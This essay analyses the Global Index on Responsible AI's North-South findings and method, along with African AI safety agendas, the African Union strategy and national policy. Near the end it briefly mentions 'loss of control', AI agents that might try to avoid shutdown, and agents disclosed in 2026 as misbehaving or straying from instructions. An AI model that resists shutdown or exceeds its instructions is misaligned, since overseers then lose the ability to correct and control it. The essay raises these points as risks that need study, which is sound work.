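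The gap in enforceable rules is even wider. About 78% of the South's cases are non-binding (voluntary or advisory), compared with 42% of the North's. Based on these shares and the topic counts, the average Southern country has binding rules on about one topic, and the average Northern country on more than six. Much of the North's lead comes from the EU AI Act. In a foreword to the 2026 report, Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, attributes roughly two-thirds of all enforceable protections gained since the first edition to that law.

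Dhar thinks Southern governments avoid binding rules because they lack bargaining power, not legal skill. They depend on technology they can't yet replace, so its owners can resist regulation. This explanation fits Adams's theory of empire, but Dhar's own examples complicate it. Peru has written one of the South's most comprehensive binding AI laws, and Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise, although both countries depend on foreign technology. Bargaining power also can't easily explain why so few states disclose their own systems, since a government doesn't need permission from foreign technology companies to publish a list of the algorithms its welfare office uses.

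The index's rankings don't divide neatly between the Global North and South. Brazil (63.30), Chile (61.91), Uruguay (56.99) and Colombia (54.74) all scored higher than the United States (53.34). The United States has the most powerful AI companies but ranks in the middle on rights protection, which is consistent with Adams's view that owning AI and governing it well are different things.

### Africa

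Africa has the lowest regional average, at 22. Of the 39 African countries in the second edition, six score above the global average:

| Country | 2026 score |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 45.93 |
| Egypt | 41.26 |
| Kenya | 39.53 |
| Ghana | 38.43 |
| Benin | 37.01 |
| Morocco | above the global average of about 35 |

Nigeria ranked 38th in the world. Whitehead (2026) warns in the headline of *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* that this "is not the same as deploying AI". The warning is fair, since investors might mistake the ranking for a measure of the country's technology sector.

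The Global Center on AI Governance documented 170 African cases in which a framework covers one of the Center's topics. About 36 of them (21%) are legally enforceable, an average of less than one for each of the 39 countries. Most of the others are strategies, guidance or drafts.

Implementation varies widely by subject. African countries have more frameworks on ethics and sustainability than on any other subject, but show evidence of implementing only 20.45% of them. The rate for labour and skills is 65.52%, and this is the only dimension where Africa exceeds the global average. Both percentages match small counts, 9 out of 44 and 19 out of 29, so a few more active ministries could change either figure noticeably. The higher rate may also reflect training courses more than workers' rights, because reskilling policies are much more common worldwide than labour protections.

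Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, writes in another foreword that governments with low implementation scores may lack money, staff or the technical ability to evaluate a system, rather than ambition. This explanation is persuasive for work that takes scarce expertise, such as testing a medical model. It is less so for making an existing guideline binding, although a binding rule also needs someone to enforce it.

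### Does the Index reward paperwork?

Adams and colleagues acknowledged that the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI didn't measure whether AI systems met responsible AI standards, what large technology companies were doing, or how good a country's frameworks were. Countries scored highest on international cooperation, largely because they could cite their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. All 193 UNESCO members had adopted it, so this showed little about any one of them.

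The second edition drops international cooperation as an indicator and puts more weight on evidence of implementation. But budgets and monitoring plans are still inputs, and don't show whether a policy has helped anyone. A country could have a staffed office for algorithmic complaints that had never ruled in a complainant's favour. The Index still leaves out individual AI systems and company conduct, which matters a good deal for Adams's wider argument, since most of the power she describes in *The New Empire of AI* belongs to companies.

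The method also favours governments that publish a lot. Researchers can only record what they can find, so a ministry that enforces a rule without publicising it may score worse than one that issues press releases about a pilot project. Because the penalty for misuse is capped at 10%, published policies can outweigh misuse of AI in a country's score. The Center documented unacceptable-risk AI in Kenya and Ghana, which still came third and fourth in Africa.

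Justin Vaïsse of the Paris Peace Forum, which gave the project an award, thought the index's method was solid, though he wrote in the first edition that making any index has more in common with a sausage factory than with a scientific protocol. The index is a solid survey of what governments have written down and started to organise, and its open data lets others check individual entries, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people are safer.

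### The head start of rich countries

The 2024 coefficients favored richer countries because they usually score better on measures such as government effectiveness and corruption. Four of the six series share their names with World Bank indicators that are based on perceptions. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) describes 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and expert assessments, some from commercial data providers. A country with a poor reputation could therefore lose points on an AI law before anyone had seen how the law worked.

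Some adjustment was still sensible, because the same privacy law protects people better where judges are independent. Without it, the index would give governments credit for laws they never meant to obey. But the adjustment produced part of the South's lag in the 2024 scores, which is a problem when Adams or anyone else uses those scores to show that the South is behind.

The 2026 method seems to replace the coefficients with the enabling conditions pillar. The rule of law is now one of 15 indicators in that pillar, so weak courts lower a country's score on the pillar but no longer lower its score for every policy. Several other indicators still favour rich countries. One is the affordability of devices, which a government can't do much to change through AI policy. But these scoring choices don't explain the whole North–South gap, because the counts of topics and binding rules aren't adjusted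 for wealth and also show a large gap.

This change may help explain Kyrgyzstan's surprising rise from 7.40 in 2024 to 51.64 in 2026. Over the same period, South Korea rose from 36.18 to 47.69 and Singapore fell from 53.77 to 45.21, leaving both behind Kyrgyzstan. The Center doesn't explain the result in its press release, so any account is partly guesswork.

Legislation is the most likely reason Kyrgyzstan outscored Singapore and South Korea. Its president signed a Digital Code with a chapter on AI in mid-2025, shortly before the data period closed, and one broad law can cover many of the Index's topics. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance and testing tools, which may be excellent but aren't binding. Legislation is a weaker explanation for South Korea's lower score, because its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024. A misuse penalty could in theory explain that gap,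 since South Korea's score before a full 10% deduction would have been about 53, but the same calculation gives Singapore only about 50, which is too low to close its gap. Kyrgyzstan's hydropower may also have raised its score slightly through the low-carbon energy indicator.

If this is right, the result is a reasonable comparison of written rules, but it would be a poor guide to where people could expect help if an algorithm wrongly refused them a loan. The Index will look more convincing if Kyrgyzstan's future scores depend on how its government applies the code.

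### Rivals and influence

Most well-known AI indices measure something other than responsible AI. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices about developing and adopting AI from those about governance and ethics. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which mainly measures national capacity, ranked Singapore third in the world in 2024. A minister could cite whichever kind of ranking was more favourable, and both could be accurate because they measure different things.

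The Index's closest rival is the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which grades countries on how well their AI policies fit democratic values. Its first edition, from 2021, covered only 30 countries, though its publisher calls it the first worldwide assessment of AI policies and practices. Adams's team calls the Index the first tool to set globally relevant benchmarks for responsible AI. The Index has a better claim to originality for its reach, particularly its use of local researchers in dozens of African countries that other surveys had mostly passed over.

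Detailed independent criticism of the Index is hard to find. Much of the commentary comes from organisations that helped to produce it, such as the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia. *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (LIRNEasia, 2024) does acknowledge that cultural and political biases limit any index.

Evidence of influence on governments is also thin. The East-West Management Institute, another partner, states in *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* that the first edition informed AI policy in countries such as Kenya and Colombia, but doesn't identify a policy or say what changed. The Global Center on AI Governance counts more than 30 publications that referred to the Index in 2025/2026, including some by the OECD, UNICEF's research office and the governments of New Zealand and Australia. These citations show that officials know about the Index, but a government can cite a ranking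 without changing any decision. Kenya's score rose from 8.79 to 39.53 between editions and Colombia's from 23.84 to 54.74, but the method also changed, so those gains can't show that the Index influenced either country.

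## What does Adams want from AI safety and from African governments?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, and much of the debate is about which harms should count. Governments took up the subject in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on "frontier" AI, the most advanced models, and several rich countries then set up institutes to test them. Some people in the field worry most about existential risk, the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

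Adams thinks this debate has developed with too little African involvement. Her most detailed response is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper with 25 authors. Samuel Segun, a senior researcher at the Center, led the work.

Adams openly makes two complaints about AI safety, that the wrong people set the agenda and that they treat safety as a technical matter. Critics often conflate these with a third complaint, that existential risk crowds out harms already happening. The white paper includes existential risk in its definition of AI safety.

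### Who sets the agenda

In the latest annual report of the Global Center on AI Governance, Adams objects to powerful companies and states shaping AI "in spaces far removed from the people most affected". The membership of the international network of AI safety institutes supports her point. Kenya was the only African member when the white paper came out, and Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, still counted only one African member. They also cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, so Africa's absence can make the tests worse as well as unfair.

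It is less clear that more seats would change much. In *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026), the digital governance researcher Emrys Schoemaker describes four models of AI governance that competed for support in July 2026. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body anchored in the United States. China launched a cooperation body aimed at the Global South, and a US-led alliance on chips and minerals was already operating. Schoemaker argues that poorer states can choose a patron but cannot design an alternative.

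Adams favours working through the UN. In an interview for UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, she calls for the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue to include indigenous perspectives and public input, and for AI infrastructure to be treated as a "global commons". Sharing infrastructure would do more than a seat on a panel, but the UN doesn't have any chips of its own to share.

### Is safety too technical?

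Segun and colleagues warn that while powerful states focus on technical safety, global governance may overlook the social and economic damage to which Africa is more vulnerable. In the second edition of the Index, the Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of 135 countries. Only 49 countries (36%) had frameworks that address AI-enabled misinformation and violence.

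The count of 35 is probably too low, because researchers depend on journalists and campaigners to expose misuse, and the most repressive states silence both. But neither figure shows that technical work displaced anything. Regulators' time spent testing models isn't the reason a government uses AI to track its critics.

In much of Africa, the problem was a lack of any safety work. The white paper draws on the Index's first edition, which found activity on safety, accuracy and reliability in 11 of 41 African countries. Only Kenya had evidence of activity in all three of the Index's pillars, and its government's contribution was a passage in a digital masterplan that called for more research and a future strategy.

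### Does existential risk crowd out everything else?

Segun and colleagues divide risks into "immediate" ones and "remote" ones that could be catastrophic, but say very little about the catastrophic ones. This is clearest in their use of "loss of control", which usually means that an AI system acts in ways people can't correct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose categories they adopt, treats this as a kind of malfunction. They move it to a section on malicious use, which they devote to armed drones, mercenaries and terrorists who might steal military technology. These are serious dangers, but in all of them a person still controls the technology.

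People close to Adams are more openly impatient with the subject. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a webinar with Segun, sets aside "familiar concerns" such as rogue algorithms and existential threats to ask whose safety is at stake in Africa. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* accepts that talk of extinction can focus attention and funding, but calls it counterproductive when it crowds out other research. The Global Center on AI Governance has nonetheless published a seven-part series on what debates about frontier AI safety mean for Africa's development, which suggests it doesn't consider them a distraction.

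African governments show no sign of neglecting present harms because of existential risk. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African states and the African Union (AU), along with the strategies of thirteen countries and the AU. Where these documents covered safety, they were overwhelmingly about near-term problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms and data privacy. Concentration of power and the dangers of more capable systems got almost no attention. The coding relies on two researchers' judgement, but the pattern is lopsided enough that some disagreement over the coding wouldn't change it. If existential risk is drawing attention away from present harms, this is happening at international summits and in research budgets.

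Public opinion in South Africa seems closer to Adams's priorities. In The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), two of the researchers behind the Center's survey report that concerns about technology are "less about it taking over" than about how to use it or get access to it. But most respondents knew little or nothing about AI, and people can't worry about risks they haven't heard of. The result therefore reflects present concerns fairly well but is a poor guide to what an informed public would want.

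### The African agenda

The white paper sorts African harms into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, meaning damage from the wide use of AI across society. One of its examples of malicious use comes from Ghana, where OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing the presidential election. Fraudsters there also use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and steal mobile money. In Uganda, police say facial recognition cameras have helped them catch more than 836 suspects, and activists fear the same cameras will be used to find protesters.

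Malfunctions can also depend on local conditions. A diagnostic tool that works well in Boston may fail during a power cut in Lagos. Meta's moderation software reportedly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa wrongly 77% of the time in 2020, and Meta's moderation also missed hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. The systemic risks are largely those in Adams's book, which covers jobs, water and waste, with some additions. For example, outsourced office work brings Ghana about $200 million, and the telecoms company MTN already uses a chatbot for customer queries that call-centre staff used to handle.

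Several of the paper's examples have little to do with AI. Nigeria's government wanted access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts, which doesn't require AI. Rumours led people to attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak in Congo that began in 2018, well before chatbots could have written the rumours. The paper's broad definition covers harms that a narrow one would miss, but it makes it harder to say what a safety institute should work on first.

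Segun and colleagues propose five "pillars". One is to base AI governance on human rights, with legal safeguards, accountability, and a say for affected communities in how governments and companies use AI. This pillar matches Adams's earlier work but is the least specific of the five. Another is public education through free online courses, school curricula and campaigns that teach people to question what they see online.

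The proposed African AI Safety Institute is more concrete. It would test models developed on the continent, study local risks, advise regulators and represent Africa abroad. It would also evaluate frontier models, which takes a lot of computing power. The paper puts Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1%, so the institute would have to borrow capacity from foreign governments or from the companies whose models it was testing. Starting with African-language tests of models already in use would take less computing power, and few others are likely to run those tests.

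The paper also calls for an early warning system that detects deepfakes and incitement in real time on social media, messaging services and radio. Standard tests in at least 25 African languages would check how well it worked. The tests would be useful to almost everyone, but the monitoring is riskier. The paper itself warns that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition and may use AI for surveillance. A system that detects "incendiary narratives" in Oromo could help peacebuilders calm a town, but a government could also use it to find people who are angry with it. The paper names journalists, communities and authorities as users without explaining who would run the system or what would stop the authorities from misusing it.

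Finally, the authors propose an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps, draft model rules, and negotiate collectively with technology companies. Collective negotiation addresses Adams's main worry about power better than anything else in the plan. Most African countries are small customers for a company like Microsoft or Huawei, but the AU's 55 members together have about 1.5 billion people.

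Adams is now building some of this herself. She and Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. One of its projects brings community organisations together in "learning circles" to classify and record the harms that AI does to women and girls. The Center is also a founding partner of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of fifteen organisations that launched at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* reports that the founders want to correct the South's underrepresentation in international safety governance. The network plans joint research and community-led assessments of AI. Its members include a lab belonging to Cognizant, a large American IT company, so the network isn't entirely outside the industry.

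### Extreme risks in poor countries

Some African researchers think the Global South should worry more about extreme risks. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) consider systems that could match or beat people at most economically valuable work within five to ten years. They argue that such systems would do disproportionate damage where institutions are weak, wars are frequent and exports depend on cheap labour. They expect harsher poverty, deadlier conflicts, longer-lasting dictatorships, mass manipulation and deeper cultural subordination. They also see a chance that AI which doesn't share human values could cause enormous loss of life, or even human extinction.

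This undercuts the idea that worrying about catastrophic risk is a luxury for rich countries. It also strengthens Adams's complaint about who sets the agenda, since the people who stand to lose the most have a good claim to be consulted. Most of the dangers on the list are more severe versions of harms that Adams already writes about. Extinction is different because it would kill everyone, so the case for African involvement there has to rest on Africans having as much to lose as anyone else, not on unequal damage.

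Cecil Abungu, a lead author of that paper, also co-wrote the African agenda, which cites it. The two camps are therefore less separate than they appear in public argument, and they may be able to share tools. A laboratory that can test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa has some of the staff and equipment it needs to test whether the model helps people make weapons. The Hub's register of gendered harms is a form of incident reporting, which developers need in order to learn about any kind of failure. Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation weakens democratic oversight, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power with AI later.

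Shared tools weaken the claim that attention to existential risk must crowd out attention to present harms. They also make it less useful to criticise AI safety as "technical", because much of the African agenda is technical work in neglected languages. But the overlap is only partial, since a hate-speech test in Oromo doesn't measure whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, would try to avoid being shut down.

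The white paper's classification of catastrophic risks as "remote" is also harder to defend now. During 2026, developers disclosed incidents in which their own agents misbehaved, which makes loss of control less hypothetical than when Segun and colleagues wrote. These incidents are far from extinction, but an African tax office that buys a foreign agent would need to know whether the agent stays within its instructions, and finding that out is partly a technical problem. The office would also depend on a foreign company to tell it that something had gone wrong, which gives Adams another argument about power.

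### The African Union's strategy

Adams helped to write the AU's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council adopted in July 2024. The strategy was a collective document, and she was evidently an important contributor. AI4D, the Canadian and British research programme that funds the Observatory, calls her "a lead drafter" on its website. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) says that she and Ayantola Alayande, a researcher there, were deeply involved in drafting and consultation. The acknowledgements in the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) list her last among the contributors, who include UN and AU officials.

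The eleventh of the strategy's 15 areas for action covers technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems. Under it, the AU asks governments to develop flexible regulation for advanced AI, and promises an annual safety conference and a group of experts to assess how AI affects peace and security. The AU has since appointed that group. In their white paper, Adams and her co-authors welcomed the strategy but criticised it for including little on technical safety measures, such as systems that detect misinformation. They had also warned that rich countries make safety too technical. The two criticisms are compatible, and together they suggest that Adams wants to keep technical work but have it serve social aims.

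Most of the AU's strategy depends on national governments, whose progress is uneven. African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) counted at least fifteen African countries with national AI strategies by October 2025 but found implementation inconsistent. In September 2025, Adams expected a conference in Cape Town to launch an "AI in Africa Initiative" to help carry out the AU's strategy. In July 2026, Iluobe and Selvan still described longer-term safety as peripheral to African policy. They rated the AU's strategy medium to high on safety overall, well above many member states.

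### Advice to national governments

Adams's advice has been fairly consistent. In *AI in Africa*, Adams (2022) warned that foreign products dominated African markets and might not suit local priorities. She advised governments to build on their existing digital plans and invest in inclusive infrastructure and skills. Her article in The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025) organises the advice into five areas: computing power, data, local languages, skills, and safety and governance. She notes that only about 5% of Africans with AI skills have the resources they need for advanced research. She wants African countries to pool resources, as Europe did with more than $8 billion for shared supercomputing. She also calls for an African AI safety institute and mandatory safety and ethics audits of high-risk systems.

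She doesn't rank the five areas or estimate their costs, which matters because governments will not treat them equally. A minister who reads her list will probably fund the data centre and postpone the audits. Iluobe and Selvan found that all thirteen national strategies strongly emphasised development, while six gave safety a low priority. Egypt was one of the six, although it came second in Africa on the Index, so a country can do well on Adams's own measure while its strategy contains little about risk. Politicians' speeches can be more one-sided than their strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety but its speeches scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

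South Africa shows how slowly even a sympathetic government can move. Adams was chairing the expert group tasked with developing a national strategy by 2020. The government published a policy framework for public comment only in 2024, and in September 2025 the country was still moving towards a strategy. The stated main aim of the government's *South Africa National AI Plan* (2024) is to build an AI industry through research, talent and infrastructure. Its provisional section on safety calls for strong cybersecurity and for ways to identify and reduce risks. Segun and colleagues call these "important strides", but that is generous because the plan mostly promises further documents.

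Press Council's *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* argues that the framework misses a more basic problem. It supports wider internet coverage but neglects the cost of getting online, one of the biggest obstacles to using AI. Adams's survey work shows that only 4% of South Africans learn about AI through formal education and 2% through work, so she and her colleagues want public information to reach older people and others outside the school system. South Africa's slow pace fits her earlier defence of taking time over laws, but most South Africans still know too little about AI to take part in the process.

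### Would regulation hold back African AI?

Many African leaders fear that rules will stifle an industry that barely exists. The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu has gone further, arguing that Africa shouldn't even be talking about AI while it lacks ordinary electricity. On this view, safety can wait until countries are richer. Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". They argue that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that governments which wait may find their infrastructure and standards hard to change.

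Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make a similar case in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, and two of the three also co-wrote the African agenda. Adams's article in The Conversation fits this view, describing her five priorities, including safety, as "not defensive measures but a blueprint for empowerment". She would require audits only for high-risk systems, so a farmer's weather app would be exempt, but software that decides who gets a loan would probably need an audit.

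The argument works best where buyers can't judge quality. A hospital in Nairobi has good reason to avoid an untested diagnostic tool, and a credible test could help a local company sell to it. But an audit costs about the same whether the company has five employees or fifty thousand, so a badly designed rule could protect Google from African competitors. Adams's proposed institute could avoid this problem if it tested small companies' products for free. That would make the institute more expensive, and her plan doesn't yet specify who would pay for it.
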